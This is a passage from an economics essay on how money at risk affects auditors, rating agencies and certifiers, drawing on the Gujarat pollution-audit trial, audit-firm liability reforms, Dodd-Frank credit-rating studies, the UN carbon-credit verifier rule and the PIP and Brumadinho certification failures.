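Around that time, the researchers also assigned auditors to plants again and showed the auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. An auditor that saw its score might have become more careful even if no money depended on it.

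The estimate also depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the pay. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell steadily during the first year, and by the end the fitted gap between the two systems had disappeared. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to plants becoming cleaner.

That is probably only part of the explanation. The trend implies a fall of about 0.44 standard deviations over two years, twice the drop in actual pollution that the final survey measured. The drop was even smaller among plants that submitted audit reports, the group the trend describes. Some auditors may have become more lenient as they learned that inaccurate readings carried no penalty. If so, accuracy pay may have mattered mainly because it kept the effect of the first-year changes from wearing off.

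### When money at risk makes a difference

Evidence from Argentina suggests that having money at risk matters only when monitoring is within a certain range. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied the prices public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997. The supplies were the same everywhere, so high prices suggested that officials were taking bribes or kickbacks.

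Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months of the crackdown. They later rose but stayed 10 per cent below their original level. Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when officials could expect the most auditing. Once auditing settled at an intermediate level, higher wages were associated with lower prices.

This is roughly what Becker and Stigler's formula predicts. The rent needed to deter a $10,000 bribe is only about $1,100 if the government catches nine bribes in ten, but $490,000 if it catches one in fifty. Ordinary pay is therefore already enough when detection is almost certain, and no plausible raise will help if it is very unlikely. But nobody assigned the wages or the audits at random, so other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the result.

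The higher fees in Gujarat gave auditors less to lose than their size suggests. An auditor that did all the measurements under the new system kept about 19,000 rupees of its 45,000-rupee fee, while one that measured nothing under the old system could keep its whole fee of 24,000. Honest work therefore brought little or no extra profit compared with the old practice. The trial was also due to end after two years, so auditors had little future income from it to protect.

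The reform combined money at risk with changes that made lying less profitable. Plants couldn't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, so they would have had to pay a bribe. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without backchecks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings, or passed some of the fee back to the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have been valuable even with backchecks. Duflo and colleagues didn't test the changes separately, so the argument is theoretical, but it fits the old system's record, which was one of failure even though decertification was a much larger penalty than losing 17,500 rupees.

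The backchecks also depended on the audits measuring something that could be measured again. A second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, and anyone could compare the two readings. In the bond formula, this made dishonest auditors much more likely to be punished than honest ones. Where a second expert might reasonably reach a different conclusion, the two probabilities would be closer together, and more honest auditors would lose money.

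The old system was also extremely corrupt. A similar reform would probably achieve less in a trade where someone already checks the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues add that the effect could fade over time if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015, after the High Court approved it. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed amount for each audit, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong. The Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reported that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work.

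3ie found that the on-site backchecks still hadn't started by 2019. Officials were reading the reports themselves, much as they had before the trial. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked staff or money, or existing auditors may have used their influence.

A plant in Gujarat can therefore no longer choose its auditor, but it can still offer a bribe, and without backchecks the auditor has much less reason to refuse. The 80 per cent reduction in false reports came from a system with backchecks and accuracy pay, so it is a poor guide to the effectiveness of the version Gujarat adopted.

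Officials in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing, and in 2019 plants there only had to certify their own compliance. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors that call for random assignment and leave fees to later guidelines. Two other clauses mention audits that the company assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment. An auditor that falsifies data can lose its registration or face legal action, but the listed penalties don't include forfeiting a bond. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could damage the auditors' credibility.

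Indian regulators use something like bonds for polluters. They can require a plant to provide a bank guarantee, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. About 3 per cent of the plants in the Gujarat trial had posted one in the year before the trial. In neighbouring Maharashtra, India's national auditor examined the pollution regulator's work from 2017 to 2022. National Herald's *CAG flags 'systemic failures' within Maharashtra Pollution Control Board* reports that the regulator had not obtained or verified guarantees from plants that broke the rules, or started forfeiture where it was required. It had also missed more than half of its planned inspections.

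## What happened when financial auditors and rating agencies had more or less to lose

Nobody has run a trial like the one in Gujarat on large audit firms or rating agencies. But legislatures have changed how much these firms could lose for bad work, and researchers have compared the work before and after. These comparisons are less reliable than an experiment. Legislators tend to act after a scandal or a crash, when firms have other reasons to be careful, and a new law often applies to the whole trade, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison.

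### Protecting partners' personal wealth

Audit firms were traditionally partnerships in which every partner was liable for every other partner's mistakes. According to an article from HKICPA, the Hong Kong accountants' institute, if a court finds the auditors responsible, their insurance may pay part of the claim. If that isn't enough, the claimant takes the firm's assets and, once the firm has gone out of business, can go after the partners' personal assets.

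Auditors can also end up paying for other people's wrongdoing. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, gives an example in which a court holds a dishonest employee 80 per cent responsible for a loss, a software company 10 per cent and the auditors 10 per cent. If the employee has no money and the software company has closed, the auditors pay the whole loss.

A limited liability partnership (LLP) protects its partners' personal assets. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Another accountancy LLP* reported that PwC had followed Ernst & Young and KPMG in adopting this form in the UK. Accountancy Age's *The value of limited protection* reported that more firms became LLPs or considered doing so after the American audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

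In *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, Lennox and Li compared British audit firms before and after they converted to limited liability partnerships. They found no evidence that audits got worse, as they should have if fear for their savings had kept partners careful. The firms didn't lose market share or charge lower fees either. In Dye's model, clients pay partly for the right to sue a wealthy auditor, so the result on fees suggests that clients didn't think they had lost much.

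The main threat to this conclusion is that firms chose whether and when to convert. Large firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to convert, and they may have tightened their procedures at the same time, which would hide any harm from converting. The firms' mix of public and private clients also changed.

The switch to LLP status might have mattered so little because partners' personal wealth was rarely at risk beforehand. Suppose a firm has £200 million of insurance and £100 million of its own assets. A £50 million claim costs the partners the same whether or not the firm is an LLP. Without LLP status, their personal wealth is at risk only if a claim exceeds £300 million. If one audit in 100,000 leads to a claim that would take £100 million of that wealth, converting saves the partners an average of £1,000 per audit, and few would work less carefully for that amount.

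### The opposite change in China

In the early 2000s, Chinese audit firms could be either partnerships with unlimited liability or companies with limited liability. In *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism*, Firth, Mo and Wong (2011) compared how often the two types issued modified reports, in which the auditor qualifies its approval of the accounts or withholds it. From 5,007 audits of listed companies between 2000 and 2004, they concluded that limited liability made auditors less cautious. Firms also issued fewer modified reports after they switched from unlimited to limited liability, which is more convincing evidence because it compares the same firms before and after the change.

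A modified report isn't necessarily a better one, since an auditor afraid of lawsuits might qualify its approval of good accounts. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) examined accounting fraud, which is closer to the outcome investors care about, and found that companies audited by limited liability firms were more likely to commit it over the same years. But the unlimited partnerships audited only 10 to 15 per cent of listed companies, and they may have turned down suspicious clients, or suspicious clients may have avoided them. The difference in fraud could therefore reflect which companies hired which type of auditor.

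From 2010, the Chinese government made all audit firms that were limited companies become LLPs. In China this raised the stake, because it removed the cap on what a negligent auditor could lose. *Legal liability, Government intervention, and auditor behavior* compared firms' work before and after they reorganised. Auditors became more likely to issue modified reports and going-concern opinions (warnings that a company may not survive), their clients manipulated earnings less, and audit fees rose. Unlike British firms, Chinese firms couldn't choose whether to convert. But because every firm had to convert, anything else that made Chinese auditors stricter after 2010 could account for part of the result.

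I suspect the British and Chinese results differ mainly because the reforms changed different parts of the stake. British partners were freed from a remote risk but still faced a large one, because their firms could go bankrupt. A Chinese limited company may have had much less to lose, so even a moderate claim could exceed it. The British conversions were also voluntary, whereas the reform in the later Chinese study was compulsory. The null result in Britain therefore doesn't show that auditors would work just as hard with nothing at stake.

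Wong, Firth and Lo, in *The impact of litigation risk*, also used the Chinese partnerships and limited companies, but to compare large and small firms. Large firms appeared to do better audits than small ones where litigation risk was low, but not under unlimited liability. The no-shirk condition would predict this if a large firm's future income and a partner's personal wealth can substitute for each other. Fees and modified reports are rough measures of quality, though, and large firms may charge more for other reasons.

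### Warnings of bankruptcy after 1995

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for American investors to sue over misleading accounts, and in most cases it limited an auditor's liability to its own share of the damages. According to *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006), the Act significantly reduced accounting firms' exposure to lawsuits over their publicly traded clients.

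Researchers looked for an effect on going-concern opinions because later bankruptcies show which companies were in trouble. Journal of Accountancy (2001) summarised a study of companies that went bankrupt before and after the Act, using a sample of 383 companies from 1991 to 1998. After controlling for company size, financial stress and defaults, the study found that auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble in the later years. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 1,871 financially stressed companies from 1992 to 2000 and also found fewer warnings after the Act.

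Both studies compare earlier years with later ones, and neither has a comparison group of auditors whose liability stayed the same. The late 1990s were a boom, and auditors may have become more optimistic, like others. But warnings fell even though the Act also wrote the duty to report going-concern doubts into law, which should have led to more warnings.

Fewer going-concern warnings do not necessarily mean worse audits. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* covers 2,921 companies that received their first warning between 1999 and 2015. Only 16.8 per cent of them entered bankruptcy within a year.

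Suppose an auditor warns 100 companies and 17 of them go bankrupt. After a reform, it warns only 60, of which 12 go bankrupt. It has missed five more bankruptcies but has given 35 fewer warnings to companies that didn't go bankrupt. A study limited to bankrupt companies would count the five missed bankruptcies but not the 35 avoided false warnings. If the old liability rules had encouraged defensive reporting, it was better to lose some of those warnings. A false warning can harm a company, because lenders and suppliers may abandon it when its auditor doubts its survival.

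The Reform Act studies are therefore fairly good evidence that auditors reported less bad news when they had less to lose, but they don't show whether investors were worse off.

### Did credit ratings become more accurate or only lower?

Credit ratings are a better test of defensive reporting because researchers can compare them with defaults and market prices. In the years before 2008, rating agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010.

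Before Dodd-Frank, rating agencies had successfully argued that a rating was an opinion protected as free speech. An investor had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and few cases reached trial. Under Dodd-Frank, it is enough that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also suspend an agency from rating a whole class of securities if its ratings are inaccurate.

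The added risk comes almost entirely from giving high ratings, because investors may sue when a highly rated company defaults, but hardly anyone sues when a low-rated company survives.

Another part of the Act made agencies liable as experts for ratings included in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. The agencies could avoid the stake by declining to take part, like the smokers who turned down a deposit contract.

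Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied how the rest of the Act affected corporate bond ratings. They used 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012, excluding financial companies. For companies with similar finances, ratings were lower after the Act, and the odds of a rating below investment grade (junk) were 1.19 times as high as before. The average rating still rose, from BB+ to BBB−, because companies were recovering from the recession.

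Dimitrov and colleagues also counted "false warnings", meaning junk ratings for bonds that didn't default within a year. The adjusted odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act as before it, an increase in probability of about 14 percentage points. Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. A downgrade lowered the bond's price by an average of 1.02 per cent before the Act and 0.65 per cent afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.5 to 1.2 per cent, though that difference was only weakly significant. Reactions to upgrades didn't change.

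Dimitrov and colleagues had no agencies unaffected by the Act to use as a comparison, so they compared industries. Earlier research had found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) guard their reputations more carefully where their smaller rival Fitch has few customers. If the Act had corrected inflated ratings, the effect should have been largest where Fitch was strong, because ratings were most inflated there. Instead, the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in the industries where Fitch was weakest and by only 35 per cent elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the agencies were protecting themselves.

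This is the best evidence for defensive reporting by large firms, but it has several weaknesses. Dimitrov and colleagues' definition of a false warning counts good ratings as mistakes. Suppose an agency correctly identifies 100 bonds that each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. If it rates them all as junk, about 95 of those ratings count as false warnings. The measure therefore rises whenever an agency rates more bonds as junk, whether or not those ratings are justified. The results were similar when Dimitrov and colleagues allowed two years for a default and counted only lower grades of junk, but this only partly removes the problem, because most such bonds still don't default.

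Their sample also couldn't show the main benefit of stricter ratings, which is fewer missed defaults, because even before the Act none of the bonds defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating.

The recession may also have affected the results. Dimitrov and colleagues checked the years around the 2001 recession and again found lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards, so that pattern can evidently occur without Dodd-Frank. In that earlier period, however, they found no link to Fitch's market share and no fall in the market's reaction to downgrades. The Fitch comparison is therefore the main evidence linking their results to the Act.

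### Replies to the Dodd-Frank study

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about accuracy. He compared ratings of non-financial companies from 2004 to mid-2007 with those during the crisis and those from mid-2009 to 2013. His main tests covered every outstanding rating, not just new announcements, because an agency could improve its record on announcements by leaving doubtful ratings alone.

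Of the bonds that defaulted before the crisis, 27.1 per cent had an investment-grade rating a year earlier, compared with none of those that defaulted during or after it. Agencies also became better at ranking companies by their risk of default and warned of defaults earlier. After the crisis, false warnings and large downgrades became rarer. In most tests, companies with similar finances received somewhat lower ratings than before, which is an improvement if the earlier ratings were too high.

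Even so, lenders relied less on ratings when they set interest rates and wrote loan contracts. deHaan thinks the agencies' failures on mortgage securities had damaged the reputation of their other ratings. Lenders' use of Fitch ratings fell less, which fits his explanation because Fitch had played a smaller part in the mortgage losses. He can't rule out other causes. He also can't credit Dodd-Frank with all of the improvement in accuracy, because it began before the Act.

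The choice of years also matters. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, analyzes 1,180 downgrades and separates the crisis from the years before it. It also separates companies that are simple to rate from complex ones by three measures: whether the company was a financial firm, how many lines of business it had, and how many regions it worked in. The ranges below cover all three measures.

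| Period | Average fall in bond price after a downgrade, simple companies | Average fall, complex companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 to November 2007 | 0.50–0.53% | 0.46–0.52% |
| December 2007 to July 2010 (crisis) | 0.96–2.11% | 1.43–2.33% |
| July 2010 to May 2014 (after Dodd-Frank) | 0.73–0.96% | 0.10–0.31% |

Prices reacted most to downgrades during the crisis. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis in the period before the Act, so a return to ordinary conditions could make downgrades seem less informative. Downgrades of simple companies were more informative after the Act than before the crisis. For complex companies, Jankowitsch and colleagues found no significant change after controlling for other differences.

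They attribute this to the cost of investigating. An agency facing greater liability can investigate more, but it will do so only if the investigation costs less than what it gains from an inflated rating. A moderate increase in liability may be enough to make an agency look more closely at a company with one line of business, but a bank with operations in ten countries may still cost too much to investigate properly.

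Dodd-Frank could also have made downgrades look less informative by ending the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD, a rule against companies giving important information to selected outsiders. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (2017) reports that agencies then became more likely to downgrade companies after earnings announcements. If the bad news is already public, the price has already fallen and will react less to the downgrade. The agencies said the change was unlikely to affect their access to private information.

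Most other studies found some improvement. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that ratings depended more on companies' financial figures after the Act and predicted defaults better. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that agencies waited for more quarters of good results before they upgraded a company, and that upgraded companies were then less likely to default or have their ratings reversed. The Act had little effect on downgrades. An agency that fears being sued over high ratings has good reason to check upgrades more carefully, and this caution seems to have made upgrades more reliable.

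Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. According to her summary in *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal* (Mike Ilitch School of Business), S&P's ratings were lower than Egan-Jones's after the Act but more accurate, judged by how rarely S&P reversed a rating or changed it by a large amount. Comparing S&P with another agency helps rule out the recovery as an explanation. But a rating may rarely change because the agency is slow to update it, so stability is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

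S&P's ratings of American state governments, by contrast, were higher after Dodd-Frank, with more upgrades and fewer downgrades, according to *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018). If S&P had responded to liability by lowering all its ratings, it would have lowered the states' ratings too. *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty* (Duanmu and McBrayer, 2024) found that agencies also disagreed more often about companies after the law, so they apparently didn't all settle on the same cautious rating.

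I think corporate ratings became stricter and somewhat more accurate, at least for companies that were easy to rate. Dimitrov and colleagues probably detected some defensive reporting, because their Fitch comparison is hard to explain otherwise. But the later studies contradict the claim that liability did nothing but lower ratings.

### Guarantees that auditors must provide

The reforms described so far changed what auditors and agencies might owe after a lawsuit. Some countries also require auditors to secure the money in advance. Spain's 2015 audit law requires every practising auditor to provide a financial guarantee against damage caused by its audits. The minimum in the first year is €500,000 for an individual auditor. A firm needs that amount for each partner or other auditor authorised to sign reports, so a firm with 20 such people needs €10 million. The minimum rises with fee income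 in later years.

Every Spanish auditor must provide a financial guarantee, which can be a cash deposit, government debt, a bank guarantee or an insurance policy. Insurance puts much less of the auditor's own money at risk than the other three, but all four serve the guarantee's purpose of making an injured client more likely to be paid. The guarantee's effect on audit quality would be hard to measure because there are no exempt auditors for comparison.

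South Korea has audit firms pay into a joint compensation fund run by the national accountants' institute. Someone who has won a final court judgment against a firm can apply to the fund for payment, which protects victims if the firm can't pay. But to the extent that the fund pays with other firms' contributions and can't recover the money, careful firms pay for part of the damage careless ones cause. This gives firms a reason to report another firm that does careless work, though each would gain only a small part of what its report saves the fund.

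### Arthur Andersen and the value of a reputation

Large audit firms have long argued that they don't need a bond because their reputation is worth more than any client. Frank Easterbrook, an American federal judge, accepted this in a 1990 case over Ernst & Whinney's audits of Continental Illinois Bank. Rothenberg (2016) quotes his opinion in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*. Easterbrook wrote that two years of audit fees couldn't approach what the firm would lose if people thought it would cover up a client's fraud, so it would have been "irrational" for any of its partners to join in.

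Clients sometimes leave a disgraced auditor even where lawsuits are little threat. Rothenberg cites research on KPMG in Germany, where auditors' liability is very limited. More of its clients left after a fraud was discovered at ComROAD, a company it audited, although nobody had sued KPMG over it by the end of 2005. In Japan, a quarter of the clients of ChuoAoyama, a PwC affiliate, left after an audit failure at the cosmetics and textiles company Kanebo.

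Arthur Andersen had at least as much to lose. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid it about $52 million, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of over $9 billion. Andersen still approved accounts that concealed large debts, although by Easterbrook's reasoning it should never have risked its name for Enron. When Enron collapsed in late 2001, Andersen's clients began to leave. The government charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying documents, a jury convicted it in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August.

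Andersen lost its whole stake, but the prospect of losing it had not prevented the failure. A large firm's future income is therefore not always a sufficient bond. That income may still have deterred other frauds, but nobody can count the ones that Andersen's partners refused to approve in earlier years.

The Andersen case is also a weaker example of dishonesty than it looks. The firm was convicted of destroying documents, not of approving false accounts, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had never worked on Enron. By 2005 almost nothing was left of the firm, whereas a tribunal could have returned a cash bond it had taken by mistake.

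Andersen's collapse left only four very large firms, and in 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability, partly because it feared that another would collapse. The remaining firms therefore had less reason to believe that a regulator would ruin them, as Cunningham worried.

Adding legal damages to concern for reputation doesn't always improve audits either. In Rothenberg's model, nobody knows how good an auditor is, including the auditor, and clients lower their opinion of it when it misses a misstatement, so it works hard to avoid missing one. If the law also sets a minimum standard and makes auditors pay damages for falling below it, an auditor can comply or do less work and risk paying damages. If the damages are modest, doing less may be cheaper, and the audit can be worse than reputation alone would have produced. As with the day-care fine, a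 small penalty can be worse than none, but the auditor in this model has no sense of moral obligation for the penalty to weaken. The model is theoretical, and high enough damages remove the problem.

### What the partner in charge has to lose

Easterbrook's argument treats the firm as one person. He acknowledged that the people who worked on an audit might have different interests from the firm, but thought the threat of a ruined career would be enough to deter them.

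An invented example shows why it might not be. A firm has 1,000 equal partners and would lose $2 billion if it were caught covering up a fraud. Keeping the client brings the firm $10 million in profit a year, or $50 million over five years. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss is $200 million, so the firm as a whole should refuse to cover up the fraud.

The partner in charge of the client earns an extra $500,000 a year by keeping it, or $2.5 million over five years. If the fraud comes out, he loses $5 million, made up of his $2 million share of the firm and $3 million in future earnings. The chance of that is one in ten, so his expected loss is $500,000. He therefore gains $2 million on average by going along with the fraud, even though his firm's expected loss is four times its gain.

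Partners in an audit firm have reason to watch one another's work. Weng, in *Do the organization types of audit firms matter to earnings conservatism?*, argues that unlimited liability strengthens that reason, because each partner can lose personal assets over a colleague's bad audit. A limited liability partnership (LLP) weakens it, although Lennox and Li found no harm from LLPs in Britain.

There is also some evidence that auditors who sign reports respond to a personal stake. *会计师事务所转制对审计质量的影响研究*, a Chinese book on the accounting firm conversions that began in 2010, found that clients' accounts became more conservative after the change, and that the improvement was greater when the signing auditor was a partner rather than an employee. This is consistent with an effect of personal stakes, because the conversion exposed partners to more liability. But firms may assign different clients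 to partners and employees, and highly educated auditors also improved more than others, which money at risk doesn't obviously explain.

Plaintiffs usually sue the audit firm rather than individual auditors because the firm has more money. In *The Wine Enterprise Investment Scheme Limited (In Liquidation) v Crowe UK LLP*, a 2026 case in the English High Court, liquidators had found that an investment company had only £6.50 in the bank. The claim accused the company's audit firm of negligence in all seven annual audits from 2012 to 2018. Because the firm was the defendant, any damages would come first from the firm or its insurer, and the individual auditors would bear only part of the cost.

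Regulators can penalise individuals more directly. In 2023, Britain's Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £21 million over its audits of Carillion, a construction company that had collapsed. It also fined the partner in charge £350,000 and excluded him from the profession for ten years. For a partner in mid-career, the exclusion would cost far more than the fine. Exclusion also penalises a partner whose firm quietly repays his fine, because the firm can't restore his licence.

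Firms can also reclaim pay, but that wouldn't be enough to deter the partner in the example. If he had to return the whole $2.5 million on discovery, his expected loss would rise only to $750,000. If the chance of discovery were one in two, however, the $5 million he already stands to lose would just cancel his gain, and having to return the pay as well would make the cover-up a clear loss.

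## Certifiers, inspectors and bonded officials

The United Nations included something close to a bond in the rules of its Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market under the Kyoto Protocol. A project in a developing country, such as a wind farm, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it kept out of the air, and richer countries could buy these credits and count them towards their emissions targets. Before a project got any credits, its developer had to hire an accredited private company, called a verifier, to confirm that the project qualified and that the reductions were real. A verifier that got this wrong might have to replace the credits at its own expense.

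### Replacing carbon credits

The UNFCCC secretariat's *Possible changes to the modalities and procedures for the clean development mechanism* (2014) explains when verifiers had to compensate for excess credits. If the mechanism's Executive Board had suspended or withdrawn a verifier's accreditation and the verifier's reports had significant deficiencies, the Board could appoint another verifier to review them. If the review found that a project had received too many credits, the original verifier had 30 days to buy and cancel as many credits as the excess. This applied whether or not the verifier was at fault, with no limit on the number of credits.

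Suppose a verifier charges $30,000 to check a project and approves 100,000 credits too many. At $10 a credit, replacing the excess credits costs $1 million, about 33 times the fee. If the price falls to 50 cents, replacing them costs $50,000, although the damage to the climate is the same. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) records governments' concern about falling credit prices.

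When the Board tried to turn the rule into a working procedure, the verifiers' trade body, the DOE/AIE Coordination Forum (2010), objected strongly that a verifier would have to pay even if the developer had lied to it, a government had supplied wrong data, or the UN had changed its interpretation of the rules since the report. The Forum said the Board was already questioning more than half of all projects on grounds of "incompetence", so verifiers didn't trust it to tell a serious failure from a difference of opinion.

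The Forum also said, plausibly, that fees were far too low for the risk. In the example above, suppose a careful verifier still has a 4 per cent chance of approving 100,000 credits too many, and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance. The careful verifier then expects to lose $40,000 on a job that pays $30,000. It has to raise its fee, avoid difficult projects or leave the market. The Forum predicted that verifiers would do all three, and that projects in the poorest countries would suffer most.

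It added that insurance would be hard to get because insurers had priced their policies on the assumption that someone would have to prove negligence. A large verifier under review might also have to buy so many credits that traders would push up the price as soon as they heard about it.

Another objection was that developers would keep their credits even if they had deceived the verifier, so the rule would encourage them to lie. This is a good argument for punishing developers too, but a weaker one for excusing verifiers, since noticing false information is a large part of their job. The Forum wanted verifiers to pay only for negligence, which it defined as "wilful neglect or misconduct", though elsewhere in the same letter it included failing to take due care. But the campaign group CDM Watch welcomed strict liability.

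### Why no verifier seems to have paid

The CDM Executive Board's *Recommendation of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2012) made a concession on fault by proposing that verifiers be liable only for professional negligence or fraud. The standard was the skill and care of an ordinary professional in good standing who worked on similar projects. Complaints had to concern a report less than three years old, and a verifier found at fault would have 90 days to replace the credits instead of 30.

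The draft also dealt with false accusations. An outside complainant had to deposit $10,000, which the Board would return if it opened a review. The deposit would discourage competitors from making false accusations, but it would also discourage a village group with a good case and no money. The accused verifier could reply in writing, ask for a hearing and appeal the Board's decision to a committee of three experts. The committee could only make recommendations, and the Board made the final decision on the appeal.

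The draft still did not limit how many credits a negligent verifier might owe. Governments meeting in Doha in December 2012 welcomed the Board's work and left the issue for a later review.

The 2014 UNFCCC paper listed ways to make the liability manageable. Governments could cap it in proportion to the verifier's fees, like John Coffee's proposed cap for financial auditors, or at a fixed number of credits, such as 500,000. But excess credits above the cap would stay in circulation. A reserve built from a small levy on all credits could replace them, but clients of careful verifiers would then pay for other verifiers' mistakes. The UN could also deduct the excess from the project's future credits, as long as the developer didn't abandon the project. The last option was to delete the rule, since the market had operated without it.

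Strict liability gives verifiers an incentive to check carefully, because those who do will approve fewer excess credits and so pay less often. The paper went too far in arguing that it gives them no incentive to do good work, on the grounds that they pay whether or not they were at fault. The better objection is that a verifier will still sometimes pay after doing everything right.

No verifier seems ever to have paid, although the UN had issued more than a billion credits by the end of 2012. The Forum knew of no case by October 2010, and according to the 2014 paper, the UN had been unable to put the rule into practice. Verifiers had an unlimited stake on paper, but it gave them no reason to be careful because there was no chance they would forfeit it.

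Accreditation was a more credible stake. In March 2010 the CDM Executive Board decided to recommend suspending the German company TÜV SÜD with immediate effect. A suspension was supposed to open the way to replacing credits, but about six months later the Forum hadn't heard of anyone using the rule.

I think the main lesson is that a regulator should settle the standard of care, the cap and the appeals process before it announces a stake. The UN announced unlimited liability first and then failed for years to agree on who should owe what.

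### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are separate companies that both grew out of German associations for inspecting steam boilers. TÜV Rheinland certified the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The certificate let PIP sell its implants with the European safety mark, which opened markets in more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. PIP was secretly filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for use in people. Many implants ruptured or leaked.

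TÜV Rheinland stood to gain its fees and whatever it saved by skipping checks. The French rulings against it concern poor supervision and don't depend on whether it knew about the fraud. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made (reported in DW's *PIP breast implants*, 2021). This check would have cost little. If a company buys enough gel for 10,000 implants and makes 40,000, the other 30,000 must contain something else.

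It was less clear whether certifiers had to look for violations. In 2017 the European Union's highest court held that they have no general duty of surveillance, but must take all necessary steps when there are signs that a device may break the rules (Wery 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*). A standard like this can reward a certifier for not looking, because a certifier that never opens the purchase records won't see any signs in them.

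PIP went bankrupt, so the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. A court ordered it to pay about $6.5 million. An appeal court overturned that in 2015, and around 1,700 women faced having to repay their compensation. In 2018, France's highest court cancelled the appeal ruling and sent the case for retrial, according to Courthouse News.

On retrial, a Paris appeal court ruled in favour of 2,700 women in May 2021. Cyprus Mail's *French court victims of PIP breast implant scandal should be compensated* (2021) reported that the ruling could affect tens of thousands more victims from Britain to Latin America. In a separate case in February 2021, the court in Aix awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or at least €39 million in total. Later awards to individuals were larger, with payments to 13 women averaging €16,555, according to The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to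 faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The highest court confirmed TÜV Rheinland's liability in May 2023. In January 2026 a court in Toulon awarded 371 women, most of them British, final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each. Most earlier payments had been advances. The scandal was by then more than 15 years old, and the women's lawyer expected more such decisions over the following two years.

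TÜV Rheinland was a large company whose assets were already at risk, so a bond would probably have added little to what it had to lose. The prospect of a lawsuit hadn't made it compare PIP's purchases with the output, and if it thought fraud by PIP was very unlikely, a bond wouldn't have changed its mind.

A bond with a narrower trigger might have done better. Suppose a certifier forfeits €100,000 whenever a spot check shows that it hasn't compared a client's purchases with its output. The sum is tiny compared with the eventual damages, but nobody has to wait for a rupture or argue about what a reasonable certifier would have noticed. However, someone has to think of the right check in advance.

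A bond that paid out only on a finding of carelessness would also have left the women waiting while the courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless. But the money would still have been there at the end, which would matter more with a small certifier that could go bankrupt or move its assets.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019 a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier. Vale needed such a declaration twice a year to keep operating the dam, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

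The declaration relied on a safety factor of 1.09, according to *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). A safety factor is a structure's estimated strength divided by the load on it. At 1.0 the structure is on the point of failing, so engineers want a margin in case their estimates are wrong. A factor of 1.09 leaves a margin of 9 per cent.

BBC's *Brazil dam* quotes a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD employee wrote that everything suggested the dam would not pass the study of liquefaction, in which solid waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. According to a second email it quotes, sent two days later, the results left the firm "in a very vulnerable position". TÜV SÜD later signed off on the dam despite these results.

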